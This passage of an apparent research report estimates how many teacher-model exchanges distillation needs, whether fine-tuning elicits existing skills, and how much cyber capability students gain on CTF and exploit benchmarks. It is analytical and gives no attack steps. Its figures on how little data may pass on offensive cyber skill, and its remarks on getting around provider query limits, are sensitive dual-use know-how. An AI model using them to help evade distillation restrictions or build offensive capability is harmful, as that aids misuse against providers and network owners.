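Shen and colleagues say that distillation is 26 times cheaper than SkyRL-Agent. That figure comes from a fitted curve, which predicts that $352 would be enough to match SkyRL-Agent's score. By their measured result for 3,000 trajectories, distillation is 16 times cheaper.

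*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* reports a smaller gap. Two versions of reinforcement learning needed 4.5 and 5.6 times as much computing as training with short teacher takeovers to bring a 3B student to the same accuracy on a question-answering task. All three started from a student already trained on full demonstrations, so the comparison covers only the later improvement.

At 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, SkyRL-Agent's chip time would allow about 3 × 10²¹ operations. That is roughly 100 times SWE-Gym's total, which includes failed runs and the student model's training but assumes full caching. A developer could therefore avoid a provider's query limits by using more of their own computing, provided the student model succeeded often enough to learn from its attempts.

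### What the estimates leave out

By far the largest omission is the student's own pretraining. A 32B model trained on 20 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a recent model, would have used

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ operations

That is more than 400,000 times as much as five passes over SWE-Gym's data. If the student is an open-weight model, somebody else has already paid for this training, so the developer spends little. But the 9 million tokens were not enough by themselves to create a software engineer. They changed how a model behaved after it had already learned from trillions of tokens.

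The comparison with reinforcement learning also leaves something out. It includes the cost of running the teacher but not the cost of training it, which may have involved a lot of reinforcement learning. Distillation is cheap partly because someone else has already paid to find the good behaviour that the student copies.

Published costs also tend to cover only the final recipe. Shen and colleagues' $1,300 for a specialist in one codebase leaves out the experiments that led to the recipe and the time of a small team with 32 chips. Testing added another 10,500 runs, because they ran a 500-issue benchmark three times for each of seven dataset sizes. The teacher's provider wouldn't have seen these runs, which used only the students. A developer can skip most of this work by copying a published recipe, but not if the target skill has no public recipe or benchmark.

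### A range for a narrow skill today

The figures below are for teaching software engineering to a student model of about 32 billion parameters that can already write code. They cover a large first gain, not matching a frontier teacher.

At the low end, training on 400 of Shen and colleagues' trajectories raised a student's score from 24.4% to 33.5%. The trajectories contain about 14,000 exchanges, in which the teacher wrote about 3 million tokens. Generating them and training the student cost $37 through the API, and took about 10¹⁹ operations if the teacher had 100 billion active parameters. These figures are for a developer who can use every run.

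SWE-smith is a reasonable high-end example of what a narrow skill takes. It raised the student's score from about 7% to 40.2%. The teacher wrote about 140 million tokens, including failed runs, over half a million to a million exchanges. The computing comes to about 2 × 10²⁰ operations with caching, or 3 × 10²¹ without it. Building the tasks, running the teacher and training the student would cost roughly $9,000.

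A narrow skill of this kind therefore takes 10,000 to a million exchanges and costs from tens of dollars to about $10,000. The second premise holds for money and computing. It is weaker for queries, because a million exchanges is a lot for one customer, though the resulting dataset would fit on a memory stick.

Both ends of the range have probably shifted since these projects. Better teachers fail less often and cheaper ones have improved, but agents now take on longer tasks. Zeng and colleagues' average trajectory was seven times as long as SWE-Gym's and had three times as many turns. Their 35B student gained 686 points on an Elo scale, which rates models by comparing their work in pairs. Training on the first 5,000 tasks, or about 290,000 exchanges, produced 447 of those points. The tasks covered office work in general, so a single office skill might need fewer.

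A cheaper teacher may also produce a smaller gain. Zeng and colleagues had GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempt the same 30,000 tasks. Both wrote about 48,000 tokens of reasoning per run, but GLM-5.3's student gained 604 points and DeepSeek's gained 369.

The largest uncertainty for a difficult skill is how often the teacher succeeds. If the teacher succeeds 2% of the time, a developer who wants 500 successful runs of 100 exchanges each needs 25,000 runs, or 2.5 million exchanges. That is still well below the 16 million in the campaigns that Anthropic reported. If runs that haven't been checked for success teach the student just as well, as Shen and colleagues found for software at a modest scale, 500 runs and 50,000 exchanges would be enough. Nobody has established which case applies to skills that the teacher can barely perform.

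## Does the data teach the skill or draw out what the student already has?

In early 2025, two projects reported that training on about a thousand worked solutions could turn an ordinary language model into a strong solver of competition mathematics. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 solutions by a Google Gemini model. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817, some by people and some by models such as DeepSeek-R1. Both trained the same student model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems that have whole-number answers.

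Much larger training sets appeared at about the same time. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained students on 800,000 samples from its reasoning model. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) used up to 1.2 million examples of mathematics, programming and science, with the open-weight model QwQ-32B as the teacher.

| Training set | Student | Examples | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
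|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 32B | 800,000 | – | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 7B | 800,000 | – | 55.5% |
| OpenThoughts3 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.2 million | 15.0% | 69.0% |

The first two rows give different starting scores for the same model because Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts at each problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues took one. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the s1 student went from 8 correct answers to 15. That gain is large, but the 7-point gap between the two small sets means little because it equals only about two problems.

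### What a thousand examples leave out

Both projects started with far more material than they kept. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions and had Gemini answer all of them before choosing 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. A model trained on all 59,000 scored 53.3%, one problem better than a model trained on the chosen 1,000, but training took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7. A model trained on a random 1,000 scored 36.7%. So a developer who collected just 1,000 answers to unselected questions would have got less than half the gain.

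Ye and colleagues started from tens of millions of problems. They used a small mathematics model to remove the ones it could solve in a few tries, then had stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, attempt the rest several times and kept only the hardest. They then read through solutions to work out what made a good one. All this must have taken far more computing than writing 817 answers.

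Someone has to select the questions only once, though. Now that the s1 questions are public, a new teacher can answer the same 1,000. Guha and colleagues report that training on DeepSeek-R1's answers brought the AIME score to 56.7%, the same as training on Gemini's in their comparison, and gave better results on science questions. Training on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers brought the AIME score to only 40.0%. With a published list of questions, about 1,000 exchanges can therefore be enough if the teacher suits the student.

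Larger datasets still improve scores. The 32B student that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 samples scored 15 to 23 points higher than the students trained on about a thousand. Guha and colleagues trained a 7B student on increasingly large samples of their final dataset, and most of its scores were still rising at a million examples.

Scores in competition programming rose similarly. Guha and colleagues took questions from OpenCodeReasoning, a large open dataset that, like OpenMathReasoning, draws on public forums and competition sites. They had DeepSeek-R1 answer the questions and trained the 7B student on 31,600 examples. Its average over three programming benchmarks rose from 17.3 to 27.5. Training on the full 1.2 million examples, of which 250,000 were programming, brought the average to 42.6, but with a different teacher.

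Developers of leading open models seem to want the larger amounts. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026), Nathan Lambert puts the usual size of a fine-tuning set at around a million prompts. He says good prompts are now often harder to get than the answers.

### The case for elicitation

Muennighoff and colleagues attribute their result to pretraining. The student had read trillions of tokens, including a great deal of reasoning, so in their view it already had the ability and fine-tuning "just activates it". Ye and colleagues hypothesize that the student must already have the relevant knowledge and that the examples must show how to use it at length. On this account, the examples show the student how to work through a problem by writing out the steps, checking them, and going back when something doesn't fit.

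One reason to think the data draws out what the student already has is that the examples don't have to be right. Muennighoff and colleagues graded only 53.6% of the answers in their 1,000 examples as correct. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports a direct test in which some Qwen3 models were fine-tuned on only correct solutions to science questions and others on only incorrect ones. The two groups improved by similar amounts, and both also got better at mathematics, which wasn't in the training data. If the students had mainly been learning facts from the solutions, the incorrect ones should have done much more harm.

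The examples don't have to be hard either, although harder ones help more. Ye and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 solve 500 problems from the two easiest levels of MATH, a collection of school competition problems. Their student could already solve 79.4% of a MATH sample that included harder levels, so it can't have learned much mathematics from these solutions. Yet training on them seems to have raised its AIME score from 16.5% to about 35%. With 500 old AIME problems instead, the student reached 51.5%. The 35% figure assumes that the 16% advantage Ye and colleagues report for harder problems is in percentage points.

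Guha and colleagues tried to remove the way of working from 12,000 examples by cutting passages of self-reflection, which they found by searching for phrases such as "but wait". The student's average score over four benchmarks fell from 51.4 to 26.3. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the edit shortened the average solution from about 11,600 tokens to 330, which removed nearly all the working and not just the checking.

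### Problems beyond the student's reach

If fine-tuning only draws out what the student already has, it should fail where the student has nothing to draw on. Some of the results fit this. After training on 1.2 million examples, Guha and colleagues' student scored 42.7% on a mathematics contest from February 2025, up from 2.0%. The contest took place after the student model's release, so its pretraining data can't have included the answers. But on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which specialists in many fields wrote, the student's score fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. A 7B model probably lacks much of the knowledge those questions require, and careful reasoning can't make up for that.

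*Physics of Language Models* (2026) goes further and argues that a skill missing after pretraining is very hard to add later. Adjusting a small set of added parameters fails, according to the paper, because a new skill needs bigger changes. Training the whole model also fails unless it lasts about as long as pretraining did. One example is combining two facts without writing down the step in between, which only began to emerge in the paper's 8B models after a trillion tokens of pretraining.

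*Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later account of the s1 work, makes the strongest statement of this view, holding that no amount of later training can elicit a capability that pretraining never supplied. As worded, this is close to true by definition, since a capability has to be there already to be elicited. It leaves open whether a teacher's outputs can also add something new.

One way to tell is to give the student many attempts at each problem before and after training. If it solves a problem once in 64 attempts before training and half the time afterwards, training has made a rare success common, as we would expect if the data drew out a skill the student already had. If it starts solving problems that it never solved before training, however many attempts it had, it has probably learned something new.

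Researchers have found both. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites several studies in which fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour without creating new reasoning ability, and others in which it increased the number of problems the model could solve when given many attempts.

A controlled experiment in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggests why the answers differ. It pretrained small models on a game, then fine-tuned them all on the same number of puzzles. Fine-tuning on the correct moves improved every model's first attempt. For the smallest models, with 20 and 50 million parameters, it also raised the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right. So the weakest students seem to have gained new abilities, while larger ones mostly became more reliable. Among models of the same size, those with better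 pretraining still performed better after fine-tuning.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning gives another estimate of what a student can achieve without a teacher. DeepSeek ran it on a 32B Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps, with no distillation, and the model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. The s1 student scored 50.0% after training on 1,000 examples. About half of the AIME seems to have been within this model's reach already, and a small set of examples was a quick way to get there.

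The Qwen model may have seen another model's reasoning during pretraining, which would weaken this argument. DeepSeek therefore repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first reasoning model. Reinforcement learning without a teacher brought it to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version, a real but much smaller gain.

The result from the 800,000 samples is harder to explain as elicitation. Training on them brought the 32B student to 72.6%, about 26 points above what reinforcement learning achieved on the same model. The large set may have taught the student things it could never have found by itself, or the reinforcement learning may have been weak because the methods were new. *Physics of Language Models* notes that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens lines of reasoning the model already has, but that long runs can extend them.

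DeepSeek used only fine-tuning to train its distilled 7B student, which averaged 42.9 over 12 benchmarks when Guha and colleagues tested it. Other developers trained that student further with reinforcement learning to make AceReason and Skywork-OR1, which averaged 52.9 and 51.6. So DeepSeek's 800,000 examples had not drawn out everything the student could do. Guha and colleagues' own 7B student averaged 55.3 without reinforcement learning, but with better-chosen examples and 50% more of them.

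At this level, a developer can partly replace a teacher's outputs with practice. Lambert describes something similar at the leading open-model companies, where distillation is most useful when a model enters a new domain and needs a frontier model's answers as a starting point. Long filtering and reinforcement learning follow, and Lambert expects distillation to account for a shrinking share of the final performance. A fairly small number of exchanges could still matter a great deal, because reinforcement learning can't start until the student sometimes succeeds. The survey cites work that partly supports this, finding that fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helped mainly when the base model was weak and could do harm when it was strong.

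### A few dozen demonstrations of tool use

The most extreme small-data result is for agents. *LIMI* (2025) reports that training on 78 demonstrations of long tasks with tools raised GLM-4.5's score on the AgencyBench benchmark from 45.1% to 73.5%. If each demonstration took 50 exchanges, the set would contain about 4,000 exchanges, fewer than any of the software datasets that produced a clear gain.

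However, GLM-4.5 is a large open-weight model that its developer had already trained to use tools, which makes it the kind of student on which elicitation should work best. The same research group produced both the demonstrations and the benchmark, and no independent replication or clear failure to replicate appears to have been published.

Smaller students probably benefit from far more than a few dozen demonstrations, since those trained on software and office tasks kept improving over many thousands.

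### Gains in subjects the data barely mentions

Narrow training data may not produce an equally narrow skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that the company's own research found gains well outside the subject of the exchanges. A model distilled from a frontier model can help someone achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity, even when the exchanges contain little about either. Anthropic's explanation is that general reasoning ability affects performance on nearly every task, so a student that acquires it improves broadly.

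Anthropic gave no figures for this. It didn't identify the student or the tests, or say how many exchanges were used, so "little" could mean anything from a few examples to several percent of a large dataset. The company also has a commercial interest in presenting distillation as dangerous. The claim therefore needs support from other sources, and there is a fair amount for ordinary academic subjects.

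Ye and colleagues trained their student only on mathematics, but its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, rose from 48.0% to 66.7%. The student also improved on mathematics problems in Chinese, although the training set contained no Chinese problems.

Guha and colleagues saw the same thing with programming. A 7B student trained only on code scored 47.3% on GPQA, close to the 48.8% scored by one trained on science. Before this training, the model scored 24.6%, about what guessing among four answers would give, so some of the gain may have come from learning how to answer such questions at all. A student trained on another code dataset scored only 36.7%, so the transfer was not reliable.

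Guha and colleagues then mixed each code dataset with the science data, and both mixtures scored 52.7%. They conclude that gains from other subjects disappear once the training set includes the subject itself. That is slightly too strong, because both mixtures beat science alone by about 4 points. But the better code dataset no longer had any lead over the worse one, which suggests that the code and science examples had been providing much the same benefit.

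Transfer can be even stronger when the teacher scores the student's own attempts. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), students practised on programming or science questions, guided by a teacher that was good at mathematics, and improved at mathematics without seeing any mathematics questions. Even prompts that only tested whether a student followed instructions worked to some extent. The choice of teacher, and how closely its training was related to the student's, mattered more than the subject of the questions. The result is weaker evidence about what training on a file of saved exchanges can do.

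Other work points to limits. *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a 4B Qwen model with training data from one subject at a time. Mathematics improved by about 20 points whichever subject the data came from. Science improved only partly with data from other subjects, and logic and puzzles hardly improved without data of their own kind. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), which covers 1B and 3B students trained to assess scientific arguments, reports that fine-tuning alone tends to produce reasoning that has the right form but is shallow and doesn't generalise.

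This evidence makes Anthropic's finding plausible, and the elicitation account would explain it. A student that has read a lot of biology in pretraining knows many facts it can't use well. Exchanges about mathematics or software could give it a better way of working, which it then applies to biology. The public experiments do show that the subject of the exchanges is a poor predictor of what the student will get better at. But they mostly measure performance on exam questions with short answers, so they don't show how much a student would gain at practical work in a laboratory or on a computer network, where it may need knowledge it never had.

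### The same examples in different students

The best test of the elicitation account is to train students with different prior knowledge on the same examples. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B, an older model with the same size and design as their main model but less mathematics and code in its pretraining, on the same 817 solutions. It then scored 10.0% on the AIME and 60.4% on the MATH sample, below the 16.5% and 79.4% that the newer model had scored before training on the solutions.

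The student's size matters as well as its pretraining. Bespoke Labs released 17,000 examples in early 2025. Muennighoff and colleagues reported a score of 63.3% for a 32B student trained on them. Guha and colleagues reported 14.3% for a 7B student, no better than the 15.0% they measured for a 7B model that hadn't been trained on them.

With more data, weaker students come much closer to stronger ones:

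| Examples | Students compared | AIME 2024 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 817 | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen1.5-32B | 57.1% and 10.0% | 47 points |
| 17,000 | 32B and 7B | 63.3% and 14.3% | 49 points |
| 100,000 | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3% and 37.0% | 17 points |
| 800,000 | Qwen 32B and Qwen 7B | 72.6% and 55.5% | 17 points |
| 800,000 | Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 55.5% and 50.4% | 5 points |

These comparisons come from different projects and pair different students, so the gaps don't form a curve. The two rows that compare a 32B student with a 7B one are the most alike, and the gap shrinks from 49 points in one to 17 in the other. The gap also shrank on an easier test, the MATH sample, where the Llama student in the third row started 27 points behind the Qwen student and finished 5 points behind. A large set, unlike a small one, can evidently make up for much of what a student lacks.

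The teacher also has to suit the student, and the strongest model isn't always the best choice. QwQ-32B's answers produced better students than DeepSeek-R1's, although QwQ-32B scored lower on Guha and colleagues' target benchmarks. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compares students trained on solutions to the same problems by DeepSeek-R1 and by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and the results differed depending on which model wrote the solutions. According to Interconnects, researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs make a student unexpectedly worse.

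A claim such as "a thousand examples are enough" is therefore incomplete unless it names the student model, especially when the number is small. As open-weight models improve, a given result can take less teacher output even if distillation methods stay the same. A provider that counts 1,000 exchanges on an account can't tell whether they are enough to pass on a dangerous skill, because that depends on the student model, which runs on someone else's computers.

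## What has been shown for cybersecurity?

Cybersecurity is the only dangerous domain where researchers have published both the size of a training set and how much a student model gained from it. Most of these measurements use capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately flawed program or system, or solves a related puzzle, to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. A computer can score each attempt by checking the submitted flag.

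### Hundreds or thousands of trajectories

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, August 2025) used the smaller of the two main datasets, fine-tuning students on 486 successful trajectories from 274 challenges. *Cyber-Zero* (2025), by the same group, used 9,464 trajectories. Both projects started from the same three Qwen3 models and tested them on the same 323 challenges.

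| Student | Before training | After CTF-Dojo (486) | After Cyber-Zero (9,464) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

With CTF-Dojo's 486 trajectories, the 32B student went from 71 solved challenges to 103, which is too large a gain to be chance. The challenges come from three benchmarks of very different difficulty, and the percentages for each can be converted back into numbers of challenges:

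| Benchmark | Level | Challenges | 32B student before | After CTF-Dojo | After Cyber-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | High school | 91 | 60 | 76 | 75 |
| NYU CTF Bench | University | 192 | 9 | 20 | 26 |
| Cybench | Professional | 40 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

Half of the 32 extra challenges were at high-school level. Cyber-Zero's dataset is almost 20 times as large, but the same student solved only five more challenges after training on it. That difference is within the margin of error, and none of the five were on Cybench.

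The smallest student, an 8B model, solved 18 more challenges after training on CTF-Dojo and 32 more after training on Cyber-Zero, the larger dataset. Weaker students needed more examples in mathematics too. The two datasets differ in more than size, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the effect of quantity alone.

In CTF-Dojo, Zhuo and colleagues found that the 32B student's score rose almost linearly with the number of training trajectories, up to the full 486. Training on 100 trajectories did not improve the 14B student's score, which was 20.1% before and 19.8% after.

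The 32B student solved slightly more challenges than either of its teachers, DeepSeek-V3 (98) and Qwen3-Coder (79). Training only on the teachers' successes probably helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading closed model earlier that year, solved 126.

CTF-Dojo involved about as many exchanges as the software projects. Each run could last 40 turns, so the kept trajectories contain at most about 19,000 exchanges. If each teacher attempted all 658 available challenges six times, the total was up to 316,000. Both teachers are open-weight models, so no outside provider needed to see any of these exchanges. Zhuo and colleagues avoided models from OpenAI and Anthropic because of restrictions on using them for distillation.

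Training on software repair did not carry over to these exercises. Zhuo and colleagues tested SWE-smith's 32B student, which solved 12.7% of the challenges, compared with 23.2% for the Qwen2.5-Coder model it was built from. SWE-smith's 7B student solved none, which suggests that the unfamiliar scaffold was the main problem. After training on Cyber-Zero's trajectories, the 32B student reached 26.3%. Anthropic has reported gains without domain data, and these may likewise depend on whether the student can use the tools it is given.

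A larger gain comes from penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 1,000 walkthroughs raised its completion rate on the AutoPenBench benchmark to 72.7%, more than double its rate before fine-tuning. The survey describes this kind of training data as human demonstrations, so the result is evidence about how few examples the skill takes, but not about distillation from a stronger model. It also warns against ranking systems by AutoPenBench score, because their training data and tasks differ.

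### Small models for defence

Work on finding and repairing flaws shows more clearly what small specialised models can do, because it uses real software. *CyberForge* trained Gemma 4 31B on 1,194 trajectories from GPT-5.4-mini and tested it on 150 C and C++ repair tasks from SEC-bench, its main benchmark. Gemma repaired 87 of the flaws before training and 109 after, while GPT-5.4-mini, its teacher, repaired 111.

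When the same student trained on 880 of its own successful runs instead, it repaired 97. So 10 of the 22 extra repairs didn't need a stronger teacher, and that part of the gain must be elicitation.

Training on too little data can make a student worse, as happened with a 12B model in the same project. It scored 8.7% before training. With Gemma 4 31B as the teacher, 220 trajectories lowered its score to 3.6%, while 440 raised it to 12.1% and 880 to 16.0%. The student mainly learned to test its repairs. It did so in 20.7% of tasks before training and 82.7% afterwards, but its success rate in those tasks hardly changed.

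The 31B student also matched its teacher on a second benchmark, which had 230 flaws in code written in languages missing from the training data. Both scores were low, with the student repairing 14.8% of the flaws and the teacher 13.0%.

Specialised training can achieve more when the task is only one step of a larger job. In *Antares*, Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3B model to find files containing a known type of weakness. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its chosen files that were correct with the share of vulnerable files it found. The model scored 0.223, compared with 0.229 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting and 0.186 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model about 250 times its size. Running all 500 tasks cost less than $1 with the 3B model on one H100 chip and $141 with GPT-5.5.

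The teacher in this project was much worse at the task than its student. GPT-OSS-120B generated the security reasoning and general research examples, about 85% of the fine-tuning data, but scored only 0.069 on the task. The 3B model reached 0.198 after fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on the task produced the rest of its score. A provider therefore can't assume that a model that performs poorly on a dangerous task is useless as a teacher. Its outputs may still supply knowledge that other training turns into a skill.

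Even so, an F1 of 0.223 is low. The model and GPT-5.5 each found only about a fifth of the vulnerable files. Vijay and colleagues report that their model scored 0.55 on the easiest quarter of the tasks and below 0.04 on the hardest, which involved large codebases with the evidence spread over many files. GPT-5.5 did better than their model on codebases above 10 megabytes.

The results are also mixed for models that only judge whether a piece of code is vulnerable. *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) describes a 1.5B student that outperformed its 32B teacher in five programming languages. It also describes a test on 834 samples of Linux kernel code, chosen so that the models couldn't have trained on the answers. The best of 23 models, 15 of them fine-tuned, was right 52.1% of the time, which is close to chance if half the samples were vulnerable. Fine-tuning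 had changed how readily the models called code vulnerable, but hadn't given them the reasoning needed to tell whether it was.

A more successful example is the scanner in *SkillMutator* (2026), which looks for malicious add-ons for AI agents. Training on GPT-5.4's reasoning raised a 7B model's detections from 13 to 67 out of 76. With another company's model as the grader, the trained model scored 3.9 points higher than GPT-5.4, a difference of about three cases. Detection rates don't count false alarms, which matter a great deal in daily use.

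### From exercises to real attacks

Contestants know that a CTF challenge has a solution. A real attacker may spend days on a system with no usable flaw, has to link many steps together, and may lose access after one careless move. *CyberForge* cites earlier findings that CTF tasks, with their idealised settings, transfer poorly to real software.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tries to narrow this gap by testing models on 70 narrow tasks, each measuring a specific skill, and on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. One range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. In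 The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled.

AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a cyber skill or because it loses track of a long plan. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, leans towards the second explanation. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concludes that open-weight models trail frontier models more in working reliably through a long operation than in basic knowledge.

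Ranges are still easier than real networks. AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Completing one shows only that a model can attack a weakly defended network.

Partial scores can mislead too, because getting partway into many systems can earn the same score as getting fully into fewer, but is worth much less to an attacker. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it well below the newest frontier models. According to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* (2026), it scored 32.2% on the ExploitBench benchmark but didn't reach the final stage, running code of its own choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. Leading US models did so in 20.

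A high score on cyber benchmarks may not lead directly to disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that sceptics have pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview on a range of these benchmarks. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, yet GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe. This is only weak reassurance, because OpenAI runs safeguards on its own service, and nobody can enforce such safeguards on an open-weight student model.

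### Models suspected of being distilled

The student models in these experiments are small, and their developers disclosed the training data. Larger open-weight models have much stronger cyber skills, but outsiders don't know how the models acquired them. The best-studied case is the GLM series from Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly called Zhipu.

The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2 soon after its release in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's cyber ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. It was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at the time, but well behind the strongest closed ones:

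| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

ExploitBench gives partial credit for progress towards exploiting known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. CTF-Archive consists of 285 difficult CTF challenges that CAISI took from an Arizona State University platform. CTF-Dojo was apparently built on the same platform, so training on public CTF data could raise a model's score without making it better at new challenges. CAISI tested the US models with their outer safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would get less from them than the table suggests.

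Noah Lebovic, who writes about security research, avoided the problem of public answers by using ten unpublished scenarios. In each, a model has to find and exploit a vulnerability without help. Lebovic's team had discovered all of the vulnerabilities. In April 2026, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) reported that the earlier GLM 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, the model it was allegedly distilled from. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, the subject of a similar allegation, often did too.

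This contradicted a White House memorandum from the day before, which said that models made by unauthorised distillation do not replicate the full performance of the original and only appear comparable on select benchmarks. Lebovic accepts that this was true until recently. The previous generation's large Qwen model had good public scores but did very badly on the same ten scenarios. The newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still beat GLM 5.1.

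Ten scenarios are too few for a precise ranking, and Lebovic says they don't cover all of a model's abilities. They test finding and exploiting one vulnerability, which is closer to AISI's narrow tasks than to its cyber ranges. GLM 5.1's lead is therefore compatible with AISI's finding that the later GLM-5.2 fell behind Opus 4.6 on long attacks.

Neither CAISI's results nor Lebovic's separate the effect of distillation from other possible causes of GLM's cyber skill. Z.ai also did its own pretraining and reinforcement learning, and no outsider can compare GLM with a version that wasn't trained on Claude's outputs. Even if Zhipu ran the reported campaign to collect cyber outputs, that wouldn't show how much those outputs contributed. GLM's better performance than its alleged teacher makes it less likely that copying explains all of its skill, but doesn't rule out distillation, since CTF-Dojo's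 32B student also beat its teachers.

Commentators have used distillation to explain both small and large gaps between Chinese and US models. If it can explain both, the size of the gap is poor evidence of distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Axios adds that this could help explain how Chinese models have been closing the gap so fast. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios' request for comment. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* instead treats Kimi K3's weak cyber results as support for the allegation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models.

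### A narrow skill or general ability?

Only experiments with known training data show how much data a cyber skill takes. In these, a few hundred trajectories can produce a measurable gain, and about a thousand made one student nearly as good as its teacher at repairing flaws. But CTF-Dojo's students started with low scores and improved mostly on easier exercises.

The strongest cyber ability has so far come with general ability. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its cyber skills, which it called "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" (quoted in *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). The model solved all 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, according to *Section 3* of its system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. The best 32B students had solved 7 of 40. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic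 Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts.

That is evidence about how such an ability first arises, and passing it on to another model may take far fewer examples. CTF-Dojo couldn't test this, because its teachers were not very good. DeepSeek-V3, the better of them, solved only 11 of the 40 Cybench challenges, so there was little expert work for a student to copy. No published experiment appears to have used a teacher as capable as Mythos Preview. A newer student such as GLM-5.2, which would start out far more capable than Qwen3-32B, might also need fewer examples.

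A few hundred trajectories from a better teacher may also not be enough. With SERA's general software data, a stronger teacher gave almost no advantage until the dataset was larger than 16,000 trajectories. Open-weight models are also weakest at sustaining a long operation, the skill for which student models in software engineering have needed the most data or practice. For now, the claim that a little data is enough has decent support for bounded tasks, such as solving an easy exercise or repairing a known flaw, but it is a guess for a complete attack on a defended network.

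There is no comparable public evidence for biology and chemistry, because a computer can't check success there the way it checks a flag in a hacking challenge. Researchers also have good reason not to publish dangerous training data or test questions. For example, CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 is private, and it measures how readily and in how much detail the model answers sensitive questions, not whether its answers are correct.

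## Which skills have real distillation campaigns targeted?

The publicly known distillation campaigns mostly targeted general agentic work, coding and reasoning. Only one reportedly targeted cybersecurity, and no count of its exchanges appears to be public.

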